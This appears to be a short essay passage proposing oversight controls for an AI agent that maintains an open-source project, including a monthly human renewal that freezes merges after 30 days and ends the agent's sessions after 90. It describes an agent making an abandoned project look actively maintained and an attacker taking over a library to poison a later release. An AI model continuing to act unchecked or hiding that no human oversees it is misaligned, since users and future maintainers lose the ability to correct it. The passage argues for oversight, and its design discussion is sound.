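An AI maintainer could make a project look active after every human maintainer has left. It would answer questions, close old reports and merge updates, so users might not realise that no human was left to handle a security report or correct the agent's mistakes. Commits under a maintainer's name don't prove that the person is still involved, since an agent such as Jules can also commit under that name.

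The agent should therefore keep its authority only if a person regularly renews it. At Larkspur, a volunteer could log in each month and confirm that somebody is reading the log and the agent's requests. If nobody did so for 30 days, the program would stop all merges and closures. After 90 days, it would end the agent's sessions, let its credentials expire and publish a notice, which the volunteers had written in advance, that the project has no active maintainer.

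This would delay some harmless updates, but users wouldn't lose much, because the agent can't publish releases anyway. Letting the agent continue could do more harm, since unchecked merges would accumulate for a future maintainer to sort out.

A maintainer who plans to leave should hand the project to someone they trust or archive it so that nobody can change it. The agent shouldn't choose a successor, because an attacker could offer to take over an abandoned library, do several months of good work, and then use the next release to attack everyone who still depends on it.
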